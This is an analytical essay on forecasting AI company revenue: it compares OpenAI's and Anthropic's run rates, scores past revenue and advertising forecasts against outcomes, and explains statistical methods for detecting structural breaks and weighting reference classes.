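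The two columns aren't comparable, because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. In an example from Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales like this. US accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

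This difference caused confusion in the autumn. In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, put it at nearly $50 billion. According to Mills, investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so the $70 billion was an estimate of OpenAI's revenue under Anthropic's method. Under that method, OpenAI's September figure was close to Anthropic's $68 billion for the third quarter, although Anthropic's revenue was probably higher in September than its average for the quarter.

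A second figure of $70 billion appeared within days. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach that level by the end of 2026. This seems to be a target under OpenAI's usual method, which would mean growth of 40 per cent in three months.

OpenAI now looks likely to miss its target of a $70 billion run rate in December. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, 20 per cent below what the company had hoped for. That implies it had hoped for about $63 billion, which is consistent with steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December. Insiders said customers had not increased their spending. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue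 growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, also links the stall to the company's newest model. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity.

Run rates also depend partly on judgement. OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's customer use, based on recent use. A few busy weeks could therefore raise the run rate without adding much to the year's revenue.

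Anthropic's figures are now more reliable because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports its sales for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, up from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The third-quarter figure annualizes to $68 billion, so the reported run rate of $65 billion at the end of July was about right.

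Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Even so, growth of 47 per cent a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, a pace no company of this size can keep up for long.

### The growth OpenAI still needs

OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, the figure Cape Fear Advisors use. Reaching $145 billion in 2029 now requires growth of 83 per cent a year for four years, down from the original 108 per cent a year for five, because revenue grew much faster than that in 2025.

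OpenAI has not published its revenue for 2026, but its run rates allow a rough estimate. If the run rate rose smoothly from $20 billion at the start of the year to $40 billion in mid-August and $50 billion at the end of September, then stayed flat through December, revenue for the year would be about $36 billion. From that base, OpenAI would need to grow by 59 per cent a year for three years.

Some of that growth has already happened, since the run rate at the end of November was well above $36 billion. A company's revenue for a year is roughly its run rate in the middle of that year, so OpenAI needs a run rate of about $145 billion in mid-2029. To reach that, it must grow 51 per cent a year from the end of November 2026. Its 2030 projection of $200 billion requires growth of about 47 per cent a year.

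The next table shows how quickly five well-known US companies grew over three years from a similar size. The last column applies each company's growth to OpenAI's estimated $36 billion. The sales figures come from the companies' annual reports, cover their own financial years, and aren't adjusted for inflation.

| Company | Years | Sales at start ($ billion) | Sales at end ($ billion) | Growth a year (%) | OpenAI's 2029 revenue at that rate ($ billion) |
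|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2023–2026 | 27.0 | 215.9 | 100 | 288 |
| Apple | 2009–2012 | 42.9 | 156.5 | 54 | 131 |
| Tesla | 2020–2023 | 31.5 | 96.8 | 45 | 111 |
| Amazon | 2010–2013 | 34.2 | 74.5 | 30 | 78 |
| Facebook | 2017–2020 | 40.7 | 86.0 | 28 | 76 |

Of the companies listed, only Nvidia grew fast enough to meet such projections, though Apple came close in the years when the iPhone took off. The list contains only famous successes, so it is not a reference class, and most companies with sales of $30 billion to $50 billion grew far more slowly. If OpenAI's revenue grew 5.7 per cent a year, the average for companies that started with $8 billion to $12 billion in revenue, it would be about $43 billion in 2029, which is less than its present run rate.

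Nvidia grew by selling the chips that AI companies use, so its sales and OpenAI's come from the same boom. Its growth shows that a company of this size can increase its revenue eightfold in three years, but it is weak evidence about what happens after the boom slows.

The growth OpenAI needs is still far above the base rate, but it is much closer to past experience than it was in 2024. No company in the records had grown as fast over five years as the original projection required, while at least one has grown faster over three years than OpenAI now needs to. A forecaster who still put OpenAI's chance below 0.1 per cent would be ignoring two years of results, but extrapolating the growth of early 2026 would ignore the past two months. If the run rate stays at $50 billion for another six months, the growth OpenAI needs to reach $145 billion rises from 51 to 67 per cent a year.

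The 2029 projection can't be scored until OpenAI reports that year's revenue, probably in early 2030. Scoring it will require the same accounting as the projection. If OpenAI switched to Anthropic's method, its reported revenue could rise by up to 40 per cent without any new sales, judging by the two September figures.

Anthropic could break the growth record before we know whether OpenAI has met its projection. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was equivalent to $5.6 billion a year, just above the revenue range of Mauboussin and Callahan's original reference class. After growing more than twelvefold in a year, it needs to grow only about 30 per cent a year for the next four years to beat AOL's record of 103 per cent a year over five years. Unlike AOL, it would have done so without a merger.

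## How have forecasts of AI revenue fared so far?

OpenAI's projection for 2029 can't be checked for years, but some shorter-term forecasts of AI revenue already can be. Outsiders' forecasts were mostly too low. OpenAI's own forecasts were slightly too low for its total revenue in 2025 and far too high for its first year of advertising.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 it asked people to forecast the combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast from 317 people was $16 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results.

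The survey's respondents were enthusiastic about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and their median forecasts for technical benchmarks were mostly close. Even Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who placed third out of 421 overall, forecast only about $17 billion in revenue. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had "completely bombed" the question.

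About half of the error came from the starting figure. AI Digest showed respondents recent run rates that added up to $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent in effect expected revenue to grow 3.4 times from a base that was too small, and it grew 4.75 times from a larger one. The two errors multiply:

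(6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9

Respondents also had a better clue than the old run rates. AI Digest told them that OpenAI had projected $11.6 billion of revenue for the whole of 2025, and pointed out that the run rate at the end of the year would be higher. If a run rate multiplies by *G* over a year at a steady pace, then

year-end run rate = year's revenue × *G* ln *G* / (*G* − 1)

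With *G* = 3 the multiplier is 1.65, so OpenAI's own projection implied a run rate of about $19 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the actual figure topped $20 billion. Adding three times the starting figures for Anthropic and xAI to the $19 billion gives a combined forecast of $22 billion, which is 26 per cent too low instead of 47 per cent.

The company's projection was therefore more useful than most outsiders' opinions. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI had raised it to $13 billion, according to investor documents reported by Fortune (2025), and audited revenue came to $13.07 billion. A forecast based on a reference class of large companies would have been much less accurate. At the 7 per cent annual growth that Mauboussin and Callahan found for companies of similar size, revenue of $4.7 billion would have grown to only $5.0 billion.

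Metaculus asked the same question in *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). By August 2025 the estimate from its 13 forecasters was $29.9 billion, within 2 per cent of the result. OpenAI's run rate was then only $13 billion, so they correctly expected rapid growth to continue for another four months. But they had already seen more than half of the year that the survey's respondents had to predict, so their accuracy doesn't show that they were better forecasters.

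Survey respondents could also give a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the outcome. Only 64 of the 111 ranges for revenue, or 58 per cent, did so, compared with 70 to 87 per cent for the other six numerical questions. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because all 111 ranges were for the same outcome, so one surprising year could make many reasonable ranges wrong at once.

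### OpenAI's subscribers in 2024

In June 2024 FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with the help of AI, estimated how OpenAI's reported revenue run rate of $3.4 billion was split among its products. It attributed $1.9 billion to ChatGPT Plus, the $20 subscription, with 7.7 million subscribers. It attributed $714 million to ChatGPT Enterprise, $510 million to the API and $290 million to ChatGPT Team, a plan for small businesses, with 980,000 seats. FutureSearch was estimating current figures, but nobody outside OpenAI knew them, so it needed reference classes just as a forecaster would.

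Three months after FutureSearch made its estimates, OpenAI had more than 10 million Plus subscribers and 1 million on more expensive plans, according to a leaked email from an OpenAI executive. *OpenAI's Financials* compares FutureSearch's estimates with the leak. It counts the Plus estimate as accurate and credits reference classes such as "viral consumer apps", combined with other evidence. It also counts the API estimate as a success, since press reports had put API revenue at $1 billion. The Team estimate was far too high, as the real number was probably around 100,000. FutureSearch blames that error on its benchmarks and its neglect of the inside view.

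The accuracy of the Plus estimate is less certain than FutureSearch suggests. A later FutureSearch report gives 3.9 million subscribers for March 2024 and 10 million for September. A constant growth rate between those dates would put June at about 6.2 million, making the estimate of 7.7 million about a quarter too high. The error on Team also affects the other products, because the estimates had to add up to $3.4 billion. Cutting Team to 100,000 seats leaves about $260 million that must have come from other products.

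ChatGPT Plus spread from person to person, as other popular apps had, while a ChatGPT Team plan needed someone at a company to decide to buy it. One accurate forecast and one miss can't show that consumer reference classes work better than business ones, but they do show the danger of applying one product's reference class to another because they share the ChatGPT name.

### A forecast for 2027

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026*, published in May 2025, forecast that OpenAI's revenue run rate would reach $39 billion by the middle of 2027, with an 80 per cent range of $11 billion to $70 billion. As a check against past companies, the researchers noted that the time companies took to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion of revenue had been falling, from 28 years for Microsoft to 14 for Google and 6 for ByteDance. They also compared ChatGPT's subscriber numbers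 with those of Netflix, Apple Music and Amazon Prime.

OpenAI's revenue passed $40 billion by mid-August 2026, about ten months earlier than FutureSearch's median forecast. FutureSearch had estimated that revenue was growing by 200 per cent a year in early 2025, but its median forecast assumed only about 100 per cent a year from then on. Forecasting slower growth was reasonable, since growth nearly always slows at large companies. But the old pace continued for another 17 months, and extending it from $8 billion in March 2025 would have given a forecast of $38 billion for August 2026.

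The researchers forecast revenue product by product, and probably made their largest mistake on agents. In their median scenario, agents earned $3.7 billion by mid-2027 and none could replace a software engineer. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025 and drove much of the industry's acceleration in 2026. They compare this with the original launch of ChatGPT, which raised OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold before growth slowed again.

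FutureSearch's pessimistic scenario, in which OpenAI's revenue might reach $11 billion if rivals overtook it, was also wrong. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI on reported revenue, but the market grew so fast that OpenAI's revenue still multiplied. The forecast is still open, and if OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion until mid-2027, the result will fall well inside the forecast range.

### OpenAI's advertising projection

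Advertising was a new source of revenue with hardly any history. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 April, reported what OpenAI had told investors to expect.

| Year | Projected ad revenue ($ billion) | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.5 | – |
| 2027 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 2028 | 25 | 2.3 |
| 2029 | 53 | 2.1 |
| 2030 | 100 | 1.9 |

The evidence at the time was a trial that had reached a run rate of $100 million in under two months. A forecaster could have tested the 2026 figure by calculating the growth it required. If the run rate rose from $100 million in late March by the same number of dollars each month, it would have to reach about $6 billion in December for the ads to bring in $2.5 billion by the end of the year. If it rose by the same percentage each month, more of the revenue would come late, and the December run rate would have to be about $17 billion.

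In May Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) repeated OpenAI's ad revenue target. The new platform let smaller businesses buy ads without an agency. By July eMarketer was sceptical of the target, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026). On 31 August OpenAI announced a run rate of $1 billion, but it would have needed several times that to be on course.

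In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave newer figures for ChatGPT's ad business. Its annualized run rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Forlini points out that a company can base a run rate on a single busy day, so the second figure may not last.

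These figures suggest the ads will earn roughly $0.8 billion in 2026, a third of what OpenAI projected. Assuming steady percentage growth between the reported run rates, they earned nearly $0.2 billion up to the end of August and about $0.3 billion from then until late November. They should earn another $0.2 billion to $0.35 billion by the end of the year.

The 2027 projection now looks much harder to reach. Revenue would have to rise about 14 times in a year, from $0.8 billion to $11 billion, instead of the 4.4 times that OpenAI planned. The 2030 figure depends on OpenAI reaching 2.75 billion weekly users, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year and $100 billion*. That is about $36 per weekly user, compared with about 65 cents in 2026. Meta earned roughly $49 per daily user in 2024, so $36 is possible, but Meta had been selling ads for 20 years.

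Axios (2026) reports that WPP Media, part of a large advertising group, expects all generative AI advertising to reach $100 billion worldwide by 2030. This forecast and the one for OpenAI can both be right only if OpenAI takes the whole market, leaving nothing for Google.

### The first years of earlier ad platforms

Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, estimated that ChatGPT's ads would earn half a billion dollars in their first full year. After adjusting for inflation, he put Google's first year at $169 million and Facebook's at $80 million, so he called OpenAI's start unequalled. That estimate of ChatGPT's ad revenue already looks too low, since the ads should earn more than that in under eleven months.

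The choice of first year greatly affects such comparisons. Battelle starts Facebook's count in 2006, when it introduced its news feed. Starting in 2008, the first full year of the Facebook Ads system, gives $272 million before adjusting for inflation. His Google figure also appears to include the fees that other websites paid to use its search engine.

The figures in the next table come from the companies' stock-market filings and annual reports and are not adjusted for inflation. Year 1 is the first full calendar year after the company launched its ads or, for Google and Facebook, its main ad system. Google's and Twitter's figures cover advertising only, while Facebook's and Snapchat's are total revenue, most of which came from ads.

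| Platform | Year 1 | Revenue in year 1 ($ million) | Per user in year 1 ($) | Revenue in year 5 ($ million) | Year 5 as a multiple of year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2001 | 67 | – | 6,065 | 91 |
| Facebook | 2008 | 272 | 1.88 | 5,089 | 19 |
| Twitter | 2011 | 78 | 0.66 | 1,994 | 26 |
| Snapchat | 2015 | 59 | 0.55 | 1,716 | 29 |

These platforms' dollar amounts would have been a very poor reference class for ChatGPT's first year of selling ads. Their median is $72 million, about an eleventh of the likely outcome, so a forecast based on it would have missed by more than OpenAI's inflated projection did. ChatGPT started selling ads with far more users than any of these platforms had.

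Revenue per user would have been a better measure. If a service with a billion users earned as much from each as Snapchat, Twitter or Facebook did, it would take in between $0.55 billion and $1.9 billion. That range includes the likely outcome of $0.8 billion but not the $2.5 billion that OpenAI projected. This success is suspect, though, because the calculation was made after the fact, it rests on three cases, and the companies count users differently (monthly for Facebook and Twitter, daily for Snapchat, weekly for ChatGPT). ChatGPT's ads also reached only some of its users for most of the year.

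OpenAI's projection has ad revenue growing 40-fold between 2026 and 2030, which is within the older platforms' range of 19 to 91 times in the last column of the table. The plan's starting level was therefore far more unusual than its later growth. Applying the older platforms' multiples to $0.8 billion gives between $15 billion and $73 billion in 2030. Battelle started from $0.5 billion and found that OpenAI would have $33 billion in its fifth year if it matched Google's growth.

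Even these multiples are probably generous, since the table includes only four platforms, all of which succeeded. Facebook had the largest first-year revenue and the smallest multiple. Battelle adds that Google and Facebook grew while advertisers were moving from print and television to the internet. In 2001 less than 5 per cent of marketing budgets went to digital ads, compared with more than 70 per cent of advertising spending today. OpenAI has to win much of its revenue from Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, which together hold 63 per cent of the digital market.

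### Predicting December's ad revenue

In November FutureSearch published *What will OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue be as of December 31, 2026?*, a forecast of December's ad revenue times 12. The median is about $1.8 billion, with a 50 per cent chance that the result will fall between $1.4 billion and $2.38 billion and a 10 per cent chance that it will exceed roughly $3.2 billion. FutureSearch started from August's $1 billion and assumed growth of 10 to 20 per cent a month, with a lift from holiday shopping.

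Outside estimates of advertisers' spending on ChatGPT differed. Sensor Tower, a data company cited by FutureSearch, estimated that US spending on ChatGPT ads rose 165 per cent from the second quarter to the third. AdClarity, another tracker, estimated that US spending was roughly flat from May to August, with many new advertisers running small tests. Both could be right if spending jumped in September or was very low in April. Neither company sees OpenAI's accounts, so they may also be measuring different samples of ads.

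FutureSearch also cites a November working paper in which visits from ChatGPT ads generated 64 per cent less revenue than visits from Google search ads. If that is typical, an advertiser who wants the same return should pay about 36 per cent as much for each visit. The paper measured immediate sales, so it could miss people who asked ChatGPT for advice and bought a week later. But advertisers often set their budgets by immediate sales, so the finding is a good reason to expect slower growth.

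FutureSearch also inferred from OpenAI's silence that the run rate had not doubled since August, because the company tends to announce round numbers and had not announced $1.5 billion or $2 billion by mid-November. Friar's remark suggests that it had doubled by then or was about to. If December as a whole comes in at $2.5 billion, the outcome will be about 40 per cent above the forecast's median and slightly above the top of its middle range. That would be an ordinary miss, since outcomes above that range should occur about a quarter of the time.

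### Who was too cautious?

The table puts the main forecasts together. A ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | Made | Method | Forecast ($ billion) | Outcome ($ billion) | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs' run rate, end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | Dec 2024 to Jan 2025 | Mostly recent growth | 16 | 30.4 | 1.9 |
| Same question (Metaculus) | Aug 2025 | Not stated | 29.9 | 30.4 | 1.02 |
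| OpenAI's 2025 revenue (OpenAI) | Sep 2024 | Company plan | 11.6 | 13.07 | 1.13 |
| OpenAI's run rate, mid-2027 (FutureSearch) | May 2025 | Product by product | 39 | 50 so far | 1.3 so far |
| ChatGPT's 2026 ad revenue (OpenAI) | Apr 2026 | Company plan | 2.5 | about 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT's first year of ads (Battelle) | Sep 2026 | Run rate | 0.5 | about 0.5 so far | 1.0 so far |
| ChatGPT's ad run rate, December 2026 (FutureSearch) | Nov 2026 | Recent growth | 1.8 | probably 2 to 3 | 1.1 to 1.7 |

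Every outside forecast in the table was too low or looks likely to be, for both advertising and total revenue. Only OpenAI itself overestimated ad revenue. Its record on established products is mixed. It slightly underestimated its 2025 revenue, but in November 2026 its total run rate was 20 per cent below its internal expectations.

Companies may be worse at forecasting revenue from new products because they have less data. OpenAI had about 19 months of subscription data when it projected its 2025 revenue, but only two months of ad data when it projected its ad revenue. It also had a motive to project high revenue, because it was raising money and preparing to sell shares. But that motive applied to both projections and only the ad projection was badly inflated, so the lack of data is probably the better explanation.

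The large ratios also look less dramatic when converted into time. The labs' revenue grew 4.75 times in 2025, so an error of 1.9 times equals about five months of growth. ChatGPT's ad run rate doubled in just under three months in the autumn. At that pace, OpenAI's threefold overestimate means its plan was four to five months early. When revenue grows this fast, a forecaster who is right about where it is going but a few months off on timing will still score very badly.

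The sample is too small to establish a general bias. The first four rows all depend on the same boom in demand between 2025 and mid-2026, and the last three depend on one product in one year. If an unbiased forecaster is equally likely to miss high or low, two independent misses will be in the same direction half the time. The chance of every miss being low drops below 5 per cent only with five or more independent misses. Publication could also bias the sample, because a startling projection or a spectacular miss is more likely to make the news than a forecast that was about right.

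Other sources add little so far. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, but the business questions in its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* were about company valuations, hiring and data centres rather than revenue. Metaculus' 2025 question about 2027, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B*, stood at 82.5 per cent when only two people had answered.

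Cotra's next forecast will be a better test. After her 2025 forecast missed, she predicted that the same three companies would have a combined run rate of $110 billion in December 2026, with a 20 per cent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 per cent chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI's $50 billion at the end of November and Anthropic's $68 billion for the third quarter already total $118 billion. Cotra described her forecast as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion, which could turn out to be too high.

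## How can you tell when the past has stopped being a guide?

Outsiders may have forecast AI revenue too low because of bad luck, or because older cases no longer apply. Statisticians call the second possibility a structural break, a lasting change in the process that produces outcomes. A temporary change, such as the lift that holiday shopping gave ChatGPT's advertising revenue in late November 2026, is not evidence of whether Google's and Facebook's early years are a good guide to ChatGPT's.

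### Pace, mechanism and setting

A break can change how fast things happen, what causes them, or the conditions around them.

ChatGPT's early growth is the usual example of a faster pace. The familiar figure of 100 million users in two months was an estimate by the bank UBS, reported in Inquirer's *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compared ChatGPT with older technologies such as electricity and the microwave oven. Adoption had been speeding up for a century, and extending that trend to 2022 implied that a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10 per cent of Americans and 10.5 years to reach 30 per cent. ChatGPT had weekly users equal to 10 per cent of the population in just under two years, and 30 per cent about six months later.

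The trend probably overstates how fast technologies spread, because Epoch AI fitted it only to those that reached 70 per cent of households. But households had to buy a microwave, while anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT for free. Other apps are a closer match, and ChatGPT's lead over them is smaller. Switch TV's *Threads dethrones ChatGPT* reports that Threads passed 100 million sign-ups in five days, helped by its link to Instagram.

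Even when one process really does break from the past, others may still follow it. ChatGPT gained users at record speed, but it began showing ads after 38 months, almost exactly the median for the older services that adopted ads.

The past can also stop being a guide when the causes of the outcome change. Showing one more web page costs a company almost nothing, but an AI model has to compute every answer afresh. Evans (2026), a technology newsletter, cites a report that Anthropic expected to pay cloud providers $80 billion by 2029 to run its models, on top of $100 billion to train them. By November Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). These costs weaken flat-fee internet plans as a reference class, but they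 matter much less for forecasting what advertisers will pay.

The setting has changed too. Facebook took more than three years to get from its first ads to a proper targeting system, whereas OpenAI opened a self-service ad platform three months after its first test. According to an earlier issue of Evans, all the main chatbots already had built-in checkouts in February 2026, though few people used them. Capital is also far more plentiful. Google raised $25 million in its main venture capital round in 1999, while Anthropic raised $30 billion in one round in February 2026. There are also new rules, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which bans online platforms from targeting ads with data about people's health, religion or politics. Ready-made ad technology makes it easier to advertise early, but a company with plenty of capital can afford to wait.

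### Testing for a change of pace

To look for a change of pace, a forecaster can fit the data twice, once with a single growth rate and once with a rate that changes at some date. The second version has more freedom and will nearly always fit better, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra freedom. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) supplies one:

BIC = *n* × ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* × ln(*n*)

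Here *n* is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared gaps between the data and the fitted line, and *k* is the number of quantities the forecaster estimated. The data better support the version with the lower BIC. If its BIC is lower by *D*, the odds in its favour are roughly e^(*D*/2) to 1, provided the forecaster thought the two versions equally likely beforehand.

The next table applies this to the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. The first five figures come from You and Bye. The last is the sum of Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI's roughly $50 billion.

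| Date | Combined run rate ($ billion) | Growth since the previous date, as a yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | – |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.6 |
| End of March 2026 | 55 | 11 |
| Mid-August 2026 | 105 | 5.6 |
| End of October 2026 | 131 | 2.9 |

Assuming a single growth rate means fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these figures, which requires estimating a starting level and a rate. Allowing the rate to change once adds two more estimates, the second rate and the date of the change. The odds in favour of a change depend heavily on that date.

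| Date of the change | Odds using data to mid-August | Odds using data to the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 3.4 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Start of 2025 | 11 to 1 | 13 to 1 |

The data available in August gave modest evidence that growth had sped up at the start of 2026, but one more figure removed nearly all of it. Placing the change at the start of 2025 looks much better, though the slower period then covers only one year of growth, which a line can fit almost perfectly. The BIC is also a large-sample approximation, and estimating four parameters from six data points leaves very little to test. At most, these figures show that growth was faster after 2024 than during it. They can't show whether a new regime began in 2026 or growth sped up for only a few months.

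### Why confirmation comes late

Most methods for finding breaks detect them after the fact. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a review of the field, covers only tests that search a finished sample for breaks at unknown dates. These tests need enough data from before and after a change to tell it from noise.

A simple calculation shows how long that can take. Suppose that a product's monthly revenue growth varies with a standard deviation σ of 8 percentage points, and that the forecaster has 24 months of data from before a suspected change. The usual standard is that the gap between the old and new averages should be at least two standard errors:

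gap ≥ 2σ × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of months before and after. If growth really rose by 6 points a month, the forecaster would need about 10 months of new data. If it rose by 3 points, no amount of new data would be enough, because the old average is itself too uncertain. Yet a rise from 12 to 15 per cent a month would take yearly growth from 3.9 times to 5.4 times, which matters a great deal to anyone forecasting revenue.

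Someone who tries every month as a possible turning point will find one that looks significant by luck, so a careful test requires stronger evidence when the date wasn't chosen in advance.

Economists also have trouble telling whether AI has changed the long-term productivity trend. Erik Brynjolfsson, for example, sees signs of a productivity revival but said that several more periods of sustained growth were needed to confirm a long-term trend (Fortune, 2026).

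People who don't wait can also easily be wrong about a slowdown. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, split Anthropic's quarterly revenue into estimated months and concluded on 15 October that it had barely grown from July to September. Less than four weeks later, Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, described a one-month surge that took the October run rate to $81 billion, 19 per cent above the third quarter's annualized revenue. Perhaps growth paused and resumed, or perhaps the monthly estimates were wrong. Run rates vary too much for one month to settle it. Ehsan also notes a warning in the filing that growth could slow sharply.

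A change of mechanism is different, because a forecaster can often see it before any outcomes arrive. Forecasters didn't need years of data to learn that AI answers cost money to produce, for example, but they do need time to find out how much difference that makes.

### How much history to use

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that discarding all the data from before a likely break is often a mistake. Old data bias the forecast towards the way things used to be, but they also reduce noise. A forecaster faces the same trade-off in choosing between a wide reference class and a narrow one.

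For a simple average, the expected squared error in estimating the new growth rate is

(*n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂))² × gap² + σ²/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)

The first term is the bias from the old data and the second is the noise. Old data are worth including in full when the gap is smaller than σ × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), which is half the gap needed to detect a change by the two-standard-error rule. So a change too small to detect can still be big enough that including the old data in full makes the estimate worse.

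The table uses the same 8-point standard deviation, with six months of data since the break.

| Data used | Error if growth rose by 3 points | Error if growth rose by 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 6 months since the break | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Plus 1 earlier month | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| Plus 9 earlier months | 7.5 | 17.2 |
| Plus all 24 earlier months | 7.9 | 25.2 |

After the smaller change, using all the old data reduces the error, though using only the most recent nine months of it reduces the error slightly more. After the larger change, using the full history more than doubles the error, but including a single month from before the change still reduces it. Pesaran and Timmermann prove, for regression models under simplifying assumptions, that forecasters should use more of the old data when the change is small, when little time has passed since it, and when outcomes have become noisier.

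In practice, nobody knows the size or date of a break. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on 5,000 simulated data sets for each of eight situations. In samples of 100 observations, when a small break came after observation 25, the average estimate put it at observation 16. When a large break came after observation 75, the average estimate was observation 62. Large breaks early in the sample were much easier to date.

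Their formula for the ideal mixture of old and new data generally did slightly worse than discarding the old data, because it relied on poor estimates of the break. When the break was small, averaging forecasts made from every possible starting date often worked best. When it was large, estimating its date first worked better. When there was no break, averaging added only two or three per cent to the squared error.

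A forecaster of AI revenue can apply the averaging method by hand. One forecast might use growth since the start of 2024, another since the start of 2025 and a third since March 2026. The average of the three would be less sensitive to a wrong guess about when things changed. This is crude with so few data points, but the alternative is to rely on a single start date.

A quicker check compares a recent window with a longer one. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations in which the average changes halfway. Using all 500 instead of the latest 250 adds an error of about a quarter of the squared difference between the two halves' averages. If that error exceeds a threshold, the method drops the older half.

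The equivalent for reference classes is to test different windows of past years on past forecasts. Theising and colleagues did this in their sales backtest, trying windows of up to 30 years. The test only shows which window worked in the past, though, and a break last year would hardly affect the result.

### Trusting the old class in part

The forecaster doesn't have to decide whether a break has happened. It is enough to give a probability:

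*P* = *w* × *P*(old class) + (1 − *w*) × *P*(new regime)

Here *w* is the probability that the old class still applies. The formula is the same one used for OpenAI's 2029 projection, where *q* stood for 1 − *w*.

Suppose the question is whether OpenAI and Anthropic will reach a combined run rate of $315 billion by mid-August 2027, three times the figure a year earlier. As an illustration, a forecaster might give this a 2 per cent chance if the record of large companies still applies and a 50 per cent chance if AI growth is a new regime. If the forecaster starts with an 80 per cent probability, *w*, that the record still applies, the forecast is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50, or 11.6 per cent.

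The forecaster updates *w* on new evidence by multiplying the odds on the old class, *w*/(1 − *w*), by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the old class applies, divided by the chance of seeing it in a new regime.

The combined run rate grew 25 per cent between mid-August and the end of October, almost exactly the pace needed to triple in a year. If growth this fast had a 20 per cent chance under the old class and a 50 per cent chance in a new regime, the likelihood ratio of old class to new regime is 0.4. OpenAI's run rate then did not grow in November. If that had a 60 per cent chance under the old class and a 30 per cent chance in a new regime, the ratio is 2.

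| Stage | Odds on the old class | *w* (%) | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 80 | 11.6 |
| After the October figures | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 62 | 20.5 |
| After OpenAI's flat November | 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 | 76 | 13.4 |

The second update uses only November, because the October total already included OpenAI's slow October, and counting it twice would overstate the case for the old class. Strictly, the 2 and 50 per cent figures should change too, since each month's growth puts the target closer or further out of reach.

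Evidence that is equally likely under both views of AI has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change *w*, however exciting it is. Better benchmark scores are often evidence of this kind, because models would improve under both views. Reversing an opinion by moving *w* from 80 to 20 per cent requires four independent observations, each twice as likely in a new regime as in the old one, which is about a year of quarterly results.

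The forecaster should also set *w* separately for each question, because a change that undermines one class may not affect another.

### Is AI growth a new regime?

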